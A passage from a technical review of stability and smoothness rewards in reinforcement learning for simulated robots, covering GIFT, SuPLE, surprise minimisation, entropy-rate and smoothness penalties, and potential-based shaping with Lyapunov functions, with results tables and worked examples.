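| PPO, Humanoid: run | 11.8 | 7.6 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

The best result is SAC on the humanoid's walking task. Before GIFT, an error of 10⁻⁴ grew to 1 in 48 steps. Afterwards it would take about 2,700 steps, so by the end of a 1,000-step episode it would have grown only to about 0.003. Task reward also rose, from 919.6 to 939.7, which Young and Pugeault attribute to fewer falls. If they are right, stability did not conflict with the task here, and the original training had failed to find a policy that was good at both.

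Young and Pugeault conclude that GIFT doesn't harm performance. The SAC results mostly support this, although the improvements are weaker than the reported average suggests. They report an average gain of 9 per cent on the three humanoid tasks, but most of it comes from running, where reward rose by 63 points with a confidence interval of ±93.5, so that gain could be due to chance. On the other two tasks, reward rose by only 2 to 3 per cent.

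The PPO results contradict the claim. Task reward fell in all five PPO rows, and on three of the tasks the confidence intervals before and after don't overlap. On the humanoid's standing task, GIFT reduced the exponent from 0.0116 to 0.0036, which would look like a success to a designer who checked only the exponent, but the task reward fell from 83.5 to 13.3.

The claim that GIFT lowers the exponent by about an order of magnitude also holds for SAC but not for PPO. The SAC exponents in the table fell by factors of 8 to 56, while the largest PPO reduction was roughly threefold.

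Young and Pugeault don't explain the PPO losses, but a bad reference trajectory is a plausible cause. A policy that earns 83.5 out of 1,000 for standing has barely learned to stand, so the robot may spend most of even its best run out of 128 on the floor. GIFT would then train the policy to reproduce that failure more reliably, and without the task reward, nothing would favor standing. Checking the reference run's total task reward before continuing would be an easy safeguard.

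On the Walker's walking task, the additional training lowered PPO's task reward from 960.5 to 903.8 and slightly raised the exponent, from 0.0455 to 0.0526. A bad reference trajectory can't explain this, because the original policy's reward was so high that its best run must have been good. The additional training probably failed to teach the policy to follow the reference. Young and Pugeault mention that the chosen trajectory may lie in a region that is inherently unstable or hard to control. That risk seems real, because they choose the run for its reward rather than for how easily the policy can repeat it. With a chaotic policy, the best of 128 runs may have scored well partly by luck.

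### Rewarding a high exponent

*SuPLE* (Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) rewards an agent for reaching states where disturbances grow quickly, the opposite of a stability reward. An agent trained with this reward learned to balance pendulums.

The name stands for Sum of Positive Lyapunov Exponents. At each state the agent visits, Nguyen and colleagues estimate all the exponents over a fixed number of steps and add up the positive ones. Because the window is short, the sum depends on the starting state, so the agent can use it to identify which states are more sensitive than others.

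They tested the reward on a single pendulum, a pole on a cart and a double pendulum, which has a second rod hinged to the end of the first. Every run started from the hanging position. This makes learning harder but is realistic, because nobody can place a physical robot in thousands of random poses. They compared the reward with a penalty for the squared distance from the upright state, a sparse reward given only near that state, and a reward for the maximal exponent alone.

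All four rewards solved the single pendulum, but only the sum of positive exponents (SuPLE) solved the double pendulum. An upright double pendulum can fall in two independent ways, and SuPLE counts both, while the maximal exponent counts only the faster one. When Nguyen and colleagues started training from random positions, all the rewards worked on the double pendulum, so SuPLE's advantage is that it guides the agent from the bottom to the top. They found that ridges of high sensitivity extend far from the upright position and lead the agent towards it, but they have no theory of how far these ridges reach in general.

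It may seem odd that a reward for instability produces balance. The explanation is that the exponent in the reward and the exponent of the finished system measure different things. Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, separate the open-loop exponent, which leaves out the policy's corrections, from the closed-loop exponent, which includes them. In one step, a small disturbance to the state changes by a factor of

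- f_x in the open loop
- f_x + f_u · π_x in the closed loop

where f_x is the effect of the current state on the next one, f_u is the effect of the action, and π_x is how strongly the policy's action responds to the state.

A motor applies a turning force u to a pendulum near the top. In suitable units, a small tilt δ follows δ″ = δ + u. Without corrections, δ grows as e^t, so the open-loop exponent is +1. If the policy applies u = −2δ − 2δ′, the equation becomes δ″ = −δ − 2δ′. Disturbances die out, and the closed-loop exponent is −1.

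SuPLE rewards the open-loop exponent of +1, which the pendulum has only near the top. The pendulum won't stay there by itself, so the agent has to learn the corrections that make the closed-loop exponent negative. At the bottom, disturbances oscillate without growing or shrinking, so the open-loop exponent is zero and an idle agent gets no reward.

Andrejev's agent also balanced a rod, but it was rewarded for a low exponent. This works because the agent controls the acceleration a, which multiplies δ in the disturbance equation, so it can reduce how fast an uncorrected tilt grows while keeping the rod upright. A motor adds a turning force but doesn't affect that growth rate, which depends only on where the pendulum is. A motor-driven agent rewarded for a low open-loop exponent would therefore do best to let the pendulum hang at the bottom. A designer has to know whether the actions can change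 the growth rate before choosing the sign of the reward.

A high open-loop exponent doesn't guarantee that the policy will make the closed loop stable. Shah and Tiomkin prove that, under optimal feedback, the sum of positive closed-loop exponents is no greater than the open-loop sum. They note that this need not hold for an arbitrary policy, such as a neural network. Even when it does hold, the closed loop can still be chaotic.

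Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can't use SuPLE to make an arbitrary state desirable, because the physics determines which states are sensitive. For instance, SuPLE would be a bad reward for a crane, whose load should hang still beneath the hook.

For other tasks, it might still be useful alongside a task reward. Shah and colleagues tested this with a successor to SuPLE called Forward CIP. They object that each SuPLE reward already covers a whole window of steps, so the return counts the same growth several times, and that the designer has to choose the length of the window. Their reward at each step is instead

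r = ln det(S + f_xᵀ f_x)

where S is a matrix that summarises how much earlier disturbances have spread. These rewards add up exactly to the logarithm of the total spread, without double counting. The agent has to observe S as well, which for a robot with 18 state variables means 171 extra numbers.

In the Walker experiment, Shah and colleagues first trained the robot on the instability reward alone, then gradually added a reward for forward speed, with a final weight of 0.1. If forward speed is the task reward, this is equivalent to setting β = 10 on the instability reward. They scored the result with a complete hand-designed running reward that was not used in training.

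| Training reward | Score | Forward speed (m/s) | Torso height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed only | 0.10 | 4.41 | 0.46 |
| Forward speed and Forward CIP | 0.60 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
| Complete hand-designed reward | 0.78 | 6.07 | 1.13 |

The robot trained only for speed scooted along the ground. With the extra reward, it ran upright at about the same speed, because a tall, precarious posture earns more than lying low. The hand-designed reward still gave a better score and a faster run, so Forward CIP replaced only part of the reward engineering. Shah and colleagues also report that four other intrinsic rewards failed to produce upright running, but that comparison is less convincing because they switched those rewards off when training for speed began and kept Forward CIP on throughout.

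Rewarding instability removes the incentive to lie still but creates an incentive to move violently. When Shah and colleagues trained a triple pendulum and a simulated gibbon without friction in the joints, the agents spun the free joints faster and faster instead of balancing. A one-legged hopping robot thrashed uncontrollably. High speeds also make disturbances grow, so the agents were maximising the reward as written.

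Shah and colleagues stopped this by adding damping to the joints, including the Walker's. Damping limits how much speed an agent can build up, but an upright posture stays just as unstable. But damping changes the robot, not the reward, so a designer whose robot has low-friction joints would face the same problem. Shah and colleagues describe fixing the reward itself as an open problem.

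## Rewards for predictable states and smooth actions

Measuring how fast trajectories separate usually requires a simulator, an equation of motion or a learned model. A designer can often avoid this measurement by rewarding the agent for visiting familiar states or for changing its actions gradually, because both rewards can be computed from a single run. But an agent can earn both by standing still, so either the environment or the task reward has to make it act.

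### The surprise reward

Entropy measures how widely a policy's visits are spread across states. If d(s) is the probability that the policy visits state s, the entropy is the average of −log d(s) over the states it visits. A policy that keeps returning to a few states has low entropy.

The agent doesn't know d, so it can't calculate this average. SMiRL, the method of Berseth and colleagues, fits a model p(s) to the states seen so far and relies on a standard inequality:

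average of −log d(s) ≤ average of −log p(s)

The two sides are equal only if the model matches the true distribution. The right-hand side is the average surprise, so an agent that reduces its surprise also lowers an upper limit on its entropy. SMiRL therefore gives the agent a reward of log p(s) at every step.

The model starts afresh in each episode, so a state counts as familiar only if the agent has seen something like it in that episode. In Tetris, for example, the model keeps a separate probability for each of the 40 cells on a small board. If a cell has been full in 10 per cent of the states so far, it contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30 to the reward when full and ln 0.9 = −0.11 when empty. Tall stacks lower the reward, and clearing a row raises it by making the board familiar again.

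Because the model keeps changing, the same board can earn different rewards at different times. Berseth and colleagues therefore add the model's parameters and the number of steps so far to the policy's input, much as Andrejev added the pendulum's recent past. The step count determines how far one new state moves the model. After 10 states, a new one moves the model's average an eleventh of the way toward it, and after 1,000 states, about a thousandth of the way.

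With this information, the agent can plan to change what counts as familiar. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it learned to go through doors in unfamiliar places early in the episode to reach a room that the enemies couldn't enter. This raised its surprise at first but greatly reduced it later. Although the surprise reward favored reaching the room, the agent found it only when Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for exploration.

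### Worlds that disturb the agent

Surprise minimisation works best where the world becomes disorderly on its own. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and the board fills up unless someone clears it. An agent trained only to minimise surprise learned to play almost perfectly, without losing, and matched an agent trained with a penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs, agents trained to minimise surprise learned to dodge. Agents rewarded for novelty got worse at both games as training went on, because a messy board or an explosion is more novel than a tidy scene.

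These results depend on changes to the games. Berseth and colleagues made the Tetris episode continue after a loss and made the Doom player invulnerable during training. Without these changes, the agent ended Tetris quickly by piling the pieces into one tower, and in Doom it died as soon as possible so that it would return to a similar starting state. In Tetris, at least, the reward favors losing early because it is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so another step can never raise the total.

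They also trained a simulated humanoid near a cliff edge, on a treadmill and on a pedestal where objects struck it. Surprise minimisation reduced falls in all three settings. When they repeated the experiment with fixed-length episodes, so that falling no longer ended the run, it still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal but performed poorly on the treadmill. The repeat is the better test of the reward itself, because ending an episode after a fall changes how much reward the agent can collect.

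Surprise minimisation, used as an auxiliary reward, sped up learning most on the harder tasks, including walking, where it also reduced falls. Berseth and colleagues chose the weight so that the task reward and the surprise reward had similar magnitudes. They expected the combination to help on tasks that require avoiding unpredictable events, such as falling or dying, and tested it on such tasks.

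To identify suitable environments, they compared the entropy of an agent minimising surprise, one seeking novelty and one acting at random. The table shows how far the first two differed from the random agent. A negative total means there was more disorder to remove than to add.

| Environment | Surprise minimiser | Novelty seeker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | −56.9 | +11.3 | −45.6 |
| Doom: DefendTheLine | −43.3 | −0.3 | −43.6 |
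| Tetris | −11.9 | +1.5 | −10.4 |
| Space Invaders | −10.2 | +1.9 | −8.3 |
| Doom: TakeCover | −7.3 | +1.2 | −6.1 |
| Carnival | −23.1 | +20.4 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | +5.8 | −4.7 | +1.1 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | +30.8 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | +17.2 | +14.3 |

These differences come from the average entropies in the paper's appendix. Its summary table gives the novelty seeker's figure for TakeCover as −1.2, which has the wrong sign, but correcting it doesn't change the overall pattern.

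The total is a rough guide at best. In Gravitar, the surprise minimiser removed more than twice as much entropy as in Tetris, yet the total is positive because the novelty seeker added even more. In River Raid, the surprise minimiser ended up with more entropy than the random agent, so it failed at its own objective. The test also takes a lot of compute, because a designer has to train a surprise minimiser to find out whether the environment suits one.

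### The dark room

In a still environment, an agent rewarded for minimising surprise can succeed by doing nothing. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to minimise surprise in two grid worlds. In one, butterflies flew at random, and the agent learned to catch them because a caught butterfly can't create any more surprises. The other was an unchanging maze, where the agent stood still and never looked for the goal.

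Neuroscientists and philosophers discussed this problem before SMiRL existed. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to minimise surprise, and critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the model used to measure it. An animal's model includes the expectation of being fed and warm, so starving in a dark room would be very surprising.

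The reply is reasonable for animals but doesn't solve the problem for the standard form of SMiRL, whose model starts each episode with no data. If the agent first sees a dark room, it comes to expect dark rooms. The reply also shifts the difficulty to the built-in expectations, which now serve as a task reward that someone has to supply.

Berseth and colleagues tried something close to this in the walking task, where they filled the model in advance with eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long. The humanoid then learned faster and fell less often than with an empty model. If the model weights all states equally, the humanoid would have to lie still for 2,048 steps, or 68 seconds, before lying still made up half of the model's data.

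Hugessen and colleagues took a different approach and let the agent choose between minimising and maximising surprise. Before each episode, a simple selection algorithm picks one of the two rewards, favouring whichever has worked better so far but occasionally trying the other. After the episode, it scores the choice by

|H − H_random| / |H_random|

where H is the entropy of the states in that episode and H_random is the entropy under random actions. The score is high if the agent made its world either much more or much less orderly than chance would. The adaptive agent settled on seeking surprise in the maze, where it found the goal, and on avoiding surprise in Tetris, where it survived to the 200-step limit.

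However, an agent can control entropy and still do badly at the task. On a large grid crowded with butterflies, even random movement catches many of them, so the agent can change the entropy most by avoiding them. The adaptive agent avoided them and scored badly. In Space Invaders and two other simplified Atari games, an agent trained on the task reward had about the same entropy as a random one, so neither raising nor lowering entropy leads towards good play.

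An earlier method combines both motives in one reward instead of switching between them. In *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018) rewarded an agent for prediction errors but subtracted a term to favour familiar situations. In a three-room environment, a larger familiarity term made the agent linger near the doors and improved its model of the rooms. The method aims to improve exploration, not to produce a stable final policy.

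### A reward without a ceiling

For robots, whose states are continuous, SMiRL models each state variable with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The reward for a variable x with mean μ and standard deviation σ is then

log p(x) = −0.92 − ln σ − (x − μ)² / 2σ²

The last term is zero when x is at its mean. The reward is then −0.92 for σ = 1, 1.38 for σ = 0.1 and 3.69 for σ = 0.01. Every tenfold reduction in σ adds another 2.30, so the reward grows without limit as the motion dies away. The reward can exceed zero because p is a probability density here, which can be larger than 1.

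A task reward usually has a ceiling, which for the Walker is 1 per step. Suppose a robot lying still has standard deviations a hundred times smaller than a walking robot's in all 24 entries of its observation. It then earns about 111 more per step from the surprise reward than the walking robot does. At β = 0.01, this adds 1.11 per step, more than the 0.95 that a good walker earns from the task.

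Reducing β helps only if the robot still moves a little. At β = 0.001, the standard deviations would have to be about 10¹⁷ times smaller before lying still gave a higher reward, and a robot that moves very little wouldn't reach that. But if the robot doesn't move at all, σ = 0 and the reward is infinite for any positive β.

Because σ covers every state since the start of the episode, it limits how much a robot can gain by lying still. If a robot takes 50 steps to fall and then lies still for 950, the fall makes up 5 per cent of the data. The standard deviation can't drop below about 22 per cent of its value during the fall, so lying still adds at most 1.5 per variable to the reward. The risk of rewarding a robot for lying still is therefore greatest when it begins the episode at rest.

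A more reliable remedy is to set a minimum value for σ. With a minimum of 0.1, for instance, each variable adds at most 1.38 to the reward per step, and a designer can choose β accordingly. The Gaussian formula in the SMiRL appendix has no such minimum. The code probably has some safeguard, because at the start of an episode the model has seen only one state, so its standard deviation is zero.

The choice of units also matters if the agent can end the episode. A standard deviation of 0.1 metres gives a reward of 1.38, but the same spread written as 10 centimetres gives −3.22. In episodes of fixed length, this shifts every policy's total by the same amount and makes no difference. When the agent can end the episode, a positive reward encourages it to continue and a negative one encourages it to stop, so changing from metres to centimetres could lead a robot to end the episode by falling over.

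### Predictable transitions

A regular gait can be perfectly predictable and still have high entropy, because it passes through many states. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, therefore penalise the entropy rate, which measures how uncertain the next state is when the current one is known. Their agent maximises

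discounted task reward − k × entropy rate

where k plays the role of the weight.

For example, an agent that alternates between two states spends half its time in each, so the entropy of its states is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Its entropy rate is zero, because an observer can predict each state exactly from the one before. For the same reason, a robot that walks steadily forward is not penalized for reaching new positions, though it might be under a surprise reward.

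To estimate the entropy rate, the agent learns a model that predicts the next state, then measures the model's error. The theory uses the logarithm of the squared error, which has the same problem as the Gaussian reward, since perfect predictions give minus infinity. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that these values diverged where transitions were deterministic, so they used the variance without the logarithm, which can't fall below zero.

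They justify this by noting that the logarithm rises whenever the variance does. That is true for a single transition, but over many transitions the average logarithm can fall while the average variance rises. For example, a policy with variances of 0.01 and 3 has a lower average logarithm but a higher average variance than one with variances of 1 and 1. The change removes the infinite reward, but it may also alter which policy is best.

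On small navigation tasks, the method led the agent to take precautions that a designer would want and that an ordinary agent did not take. The agent detoured around slippery ground, where it would have had a 35 per cent chance of spinning in a random direction. In another task, it gave up 5 per cent of its reward to switch off moving obstacles before crossing the room.

In simulated traffic, the effect depended on the road. On a motorway, the agent slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 0.1, its total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.1 because it drove for longer before crashing, although it earned less per step. At a roundabout, it drove fast to get away from the other cars. Both behaviours make the future more predictable, but a designer might not have expected the second.

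The results for the Ant, a four-legged robot, show how a larger weight can lead towards idling. The table gives averages for policies trained with PPO, and the return per step is the average return divided by the average episode length.

| k | Return | Steps per episode (maximum 1,000) | Return per step | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,014 | 808 | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 3,185 | 884 | 3.60 | 0.27 |
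| 0.1 | 2,634 | 829 | 3.18 | −0.41 |
| 0.25 | 1,612 | 965 | 1.67 | −4.77 |
| 0.5 | 1,218 | 986 | 1.24 | −6.44 |

The Ant's task reward includes 1 point per step just for keeping its body at a safe height. At k = 0.5, the robot earned only slightly more than that, so it was probably hardly moving. Its episodes also lasted longer than before, so a designer who looked only at episode length would think it had improved.

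Small penalty weights reduce the return little or not at all. At k = 0.05, the return of a two-legged walker rose from 3,145 to 3,414, though returns varied so much between runs that this could be chance. A version built on SAC avoided idling even at k = 1, where the Ant earned 6,173, or 6.2 per step. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't report plain SAC for comparison, so the penalty's effect on the return is unknown here.

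The simulator behind these robot tasks is deterministic, so the entropy that the method is supposed to minimise, which excludes the policy's own randomness, is zero whatever the robot does. The learned model's error does vary, so the agent earns its reward by staying where the model predicts well, for example by lying low or moving with a regular gait.

### Penalties on changing actions

If a_t is the list of commands at step t, the common smoothness penalties are:

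| Penalty | Formula | Average for a slow cycle | Average for a tremor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖² | 0.022 | 4 |
| Acceleration | ‖a_t − 2a_{t−1} + a_{t−2}‖² | 0.00096 | 16 |
| Jerk | ‖a_t − 3a_{t−1} + 3a_{t−2} − a_{t−3}‖² | 0.000042 | 64 |
| Energy | Σ \|torque × joint speed\| × Δt | Depends on the load | Depends on the load |

The slow cycle is a single command that swings smoothly between −1 and 1 every 30 steps, roughly like a leg during a stride. The tremor jumps between −1 and 1 at every step. Roboticists also apply the acceleration and jerk formulas to joint positions rather than commands, dividing by the appropriate power of the time step.

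The tremor's action-rate penalty is about 180 times the slow cycle's, and its jerk penalty is about 1.5 million times the slow cycle's. A jerk penalty can therefore suppress a tremor while barely penalising a stride. But all three smoothness penalties are zero for a constant command, so a limp robot incurs none of them. The energy penalty is zero whenever the joints are still, even if the motors are exerting torque to hold the robot up. Penalising the squared torque would account for that effort, but it would penalise standing more than collapsing.

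Putting such a penalty in the reward can also make actions oscillate more, rather than less, when the task reward is sparse, according to earlier findings cited in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### Smoothing the policy instead of the reward

A designer can also leave the reward alone and add the penalty to the loss used to train the policy. Without sensor noise, the difference between the two approaches follows from a simple relation:

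change in action ≈ sensitivity of the policy × change in state

An agent with a smoothness penalty in its reward can increase its return by reacting less sharply to changes in state, or by steering towards states where little changes, such as lying on the floor. A penalty in the policy loss treats the visited states as fixed and adjusts only how the policy responds to them, so it doesn't reward the agent for reaching such states.

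The best-known penalty of this kind is CAPS, which Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It changes the quantity that training maximises from J to

J − λ_T · ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S · ‖π(s_t) − π(s̃_t)‖

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and s̃_t is a copy of the current state with a little random noise. The λ_T term asks for similar actions at consecutive steps. The λ_S term asks for similar actions in similar states, so that sensor noise doesn't make the motors jitter.

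Idling still minimizes the CAPS penalties, because a policy that always outputs the same action sets both to zero. *L2C2* (2022) notes that the λ_T term links each action to the next along the whole trajectory and so pulls the policy towards a constant one. Weighting this term too heavily can prevent the agent from learning the optimal policy.

Some jitter serves no purpose, though. Mysore and colleagues built a toy task in which the agent sees its distance from a goal and the best action is to move by that distance. Standard algorithms learned to push hard one way and then the other, repeatedly overshooting the goal. With CAPS, the policies came much closer to the correct linear rule, so smoothness did not conflict with the task here.

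They then tested CAPS on a real quadrotor drone against Neuroflight, an earlier controller trained with a reward that included smoothness. PID is a conventional controller that uses no learning.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Roughness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| λ_T term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
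| λ_S term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS (both terms) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

The roughness score measures how much of the control signal is at high frequencies. CAPS drew 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent higher. Mysore and colleagues consider that error acceptable for flight, and all ten of their CAPS policies were safe to fly, whereas most Neuroflight policies were not. If a drone's motors overheat, the lower current is probably worth the extra error.

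The comparison doesn't prove that a penalty works better in the loss than in the reward. The CAPS drone also had a much simpler task reward, and Mysore and colleagues compared the average of ten CAPS policies with the single best Neuroflight policy.

### What smoothness costs

Recent methods try to smooth the policy without making it sluggish. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the difference between successive actions, much like the acceleration penalty, so the action can change quickly as long as it does so at a steady rate. ASAP, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), pulls each action towards the one predicted from the previous state. LipsNet++ limits the policy's sensitivity in every direction, and L2C2 limits it within a neighbourhood whose size depends on how far the state moves in one step.

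Ahn and colleagues argue that limiting sensitivity in every direction is unnecessarily restrictive, because a robot sometimes has to react sharply to a small change. Their method, CATS, keeps only the λ_T term of CAPS and increases its weight gradually during training. They prove that this term also brings the actions in some similar states closer together. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other.

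They compared CATS with five other methods on five tasks, using both PPO and SAC. These are the results for a two-legged walker, whose task reward differs from the Control Suite's and can exceed 1,000 in total:

| Method | Return, PPO | Roughness, PPO | Return, SAC | Roughness, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,510 | 1.682 | 4,189 | 1.268 |
| CAPS | 3,626 | 0.505 | 4,651 | 1.178 |
| L2C2 | 3,342 | 1.744 | 4,413 | 1.081 |
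| Grad-CAPS | 3,384 | 0.626 | 4,381 | 0.905 |
| ASAP | 3,754 | 0.490 | 4,466 | 0.795 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,344 | 0.993 | 4,419 | 1.093 |
| CATS | 4,071 | 0.407 | 4,714 | 0.419 |

With SAC, every method earned more than the unsmoothed policy. With PPO, CATS reduced the walker's roughness by 76 per cent and raised its return by 16 per cent. LipsNet++ reduced roughness by 41 per cent but lost a third of the return, and L2C2 didn't make the walker smoother. LipsNet++ also lost return on three of the other four PPO tasks, which supports the argument against limiting sensitivity in every direction.

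Across all ten combinations of task and algorithm, CATS never earned less than the unsmoothed policy, and it was the smoothest method in nine. Some of the gains in return may be due to chance, since the standard deviations for the walker are mostly in the hundreds. Ahn and colleagues also ran the comparison themselves, and may have tuned the rival methods less carefully than their own. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that smoothness always reduces return. The unsmoothed policies were evidently far from optimal, and much of their jitter didn't help them walk.

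Stronger smoothing can still hurt task performance. *ZAPS-DA* (2026) reports a 14.7-fold reduction in steering jitter on a simulated driving task, compared with a 2.7-fold reduction for the original form of CAPS, measured against a slightly different baseline. But the cars trained with CAPS reached their destination more often.

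## Lyapunov functions as shaping rewards, and when the best policy stays the same

Surprise rewards and smoothness penalties can both make neglecting the task the best policy. A designer can prevent this by rewarding the agent when it becomes more stable and penalizing it by a corresponding amount when it becomes less stable. These rewards and penalties cancel over a whole run, so they can guide the agent's learning without changing which policy is best.

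### Turning a Lyapunov function into a reward

Control engineers often use a Lyapunov function, V, to measure how far a system is from its target. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard conditions, which are that V is zero at the target state, is positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. Under these conditions, small disturbances stay small, and they die out if V falls at every step until the system reaches the target.

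The motor-driven pendulum is a simple example. With the corrections described earlier, a small tilt δ follows δ″ = −δ − 2δ′, where δ′ is the speed of turning. One Lyapunov function for this closed loop is V = δ² + (δ′)². Its rate of change is −4(δ′)², so V falls whenever the pendulum is moving and never rises.

To use V as a shaping reward, the designer sets the potential Φ to −V. Potential-based shaping then pays

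γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = V(s) − γV(s′)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. With γ = 0.99, a step that lowers V from 2 to 1 pays 1.01, and a step that raises it from 1 to 2 costs 0.98.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding a reward of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, set out the argument for trajectories that go on forever, with γ below 1 and a bounded potential. It starts by adding up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps:

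[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero because Φ is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which equals V(s₀) when Φ = −V for a Lyapunov function V. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. The ranking of the policies therefore stays the same, including which one is best.

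The idle policy gains no advantage either. Suppose a robot starts on the floor, where V = 1. If it gets up in one step, it receives a shaping reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. If it lies there forever, it receives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 at every step. The discounted sum is also 1, so only the task reward determines which policy is better.

Conversely, if an added reward doesn't have this form, it changes the optimal policies for at least one combination of environment and task reward. It may not change them for a particular robot. For example, a jerk penalty leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy is also the smoothest. But a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task can rely only on potential-based shaping to preserve the optimal policies.

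Designers usually know something about the environment, such as that the Walker can't get from the floor to its feet in a single step. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that the remaining possibilities include environments where the agent can control which state comes next. So knowing what a robot can't do isn't enough to make other kinds of added reward safe.

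### Paying only for progress

If a designer rewards decreases in V and ignores increases, the agent can earn reward by moving away from the target and coming back. A designer might do this because a robot has to explore, and penalizing it for moving away may seem harsh. In an environment with two states, one with V = 0 and one with V = 1, an agent that starts at V = 0, steps to V = 1 and steps back gets no penalty for the first step and a reward for the second, although it ends where it started.

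| Reward per step | Step up | Step back, discounted | One loop | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(s) − γV(s′) | −0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| V(s) − V(s′) | −1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| Decreases in V only | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 49.7 |

When an agent takes a step and then returns, potential-based shaping gives a reward of -0.99 for the first step and 1 for the second. Discounting reduces the second reward to 0.99, so the two cancel. If the shaping instead rewards only decreases in the Lyapunov function, every such loop adds to the return. An agent that could finish its task for a single reward of 10 would then do better to go back and forth forever.

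Randløv and Alstrøm described the classic case of this failure in 1998. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues recount in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that a bicycle-riding robot was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting unlimited reward without reaching the goal. Circling can only increase the total reward if riding away loses less reward than riding back gains. If the reward had been potential-based, with the distance to the goal as V, riding in a circle would have earned no more than waiting at its starting point for the same time.

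The middle row of the table is the version that Russel and colleagues propose, which leaves out γ. They claim that it keeps the optimal policies in tasks of finite length. The claim is correct if there is no discounting and every episode ends at the same value of V, but not in general. With discounting, the total is

V(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + γ²V(s₃) + …]

The part in brackets depends on the whole trajectory, so the missing γ adds a small penalty for every step away from the target. Someone who wants a stable robot might welcome that penalty, but it can change which policy is best.

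### What remains when an episode ends

In the proof, T goes to infinity, but most training episodes stop after a finite number of steps N. The total then still contains γ^N Φ(s_N), which the agent can change by finishing in a different state. For a Lyapunov function, this term is a penalty of γ^N V(s_N) for ending far from the target.

With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^N is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000, so the penalty is negligible in a full Control Suite episode but not in a short one. The penalty can distort the task even if nothing goes wrong. For instance, if V measures the distance from a standing pose and the task is to run, the robot could increase its return by stopping just before the episode ends.

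Forbes and colleagues credit Grzes (2017) with a simple solution, which is to set the potential to zero at the last step, whatever state the robot is in. The shaping reward for that step becomes V(s_(N−1)). If falling ends the episode and V was 10 just before, the robot receives 10 as it falls. This reward offsets the penalties the robot received while V was rising, so it is not a net bonus for falling. The total shaping reward is V(s₀) for every episode, as the theorem needs.

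### Queues that can grow without limit

The requirement that Φ be bounded is a problem for Lyapunov functions, because V normally has to grow without limit if states can be arbitrarily far from the target. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for queues of jobs, where the target is for every queue to be empty and a bad policy can let the queues grow forever.

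They dropped discounting and judged a policy by its average cost per step over an endless run, where the cost is typically the number of waiting jobs. Their method, STOP, adds V(s′) − V(s) to the cost. The differences cancel as before, and dividing by the number of steps T gives

average shaped cost = average original cost + limit of E[V(s_(T+1))] / T

where E denotes the expected value. The last term is the long-run growth rate of V. It can't be negative, because V isn't, so shaping never makes a policy look better than it is. If V stays bounded on average under every optimal policy, the term is zero for those policies. They keep their original cost while every other policy keeps its cost or looks worse, so the optimal policies remain optimal.

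"Stable" has a weaker meaning here than it does for the Walker. Pavse and colleagues call a policy stable if its average cost is finite, whether or not nearby trajectories converge. By this definition, an optimal policy is stable as long as any stable policy exists. In principle, then, minimising the original cost would be enough to make an agent stable.

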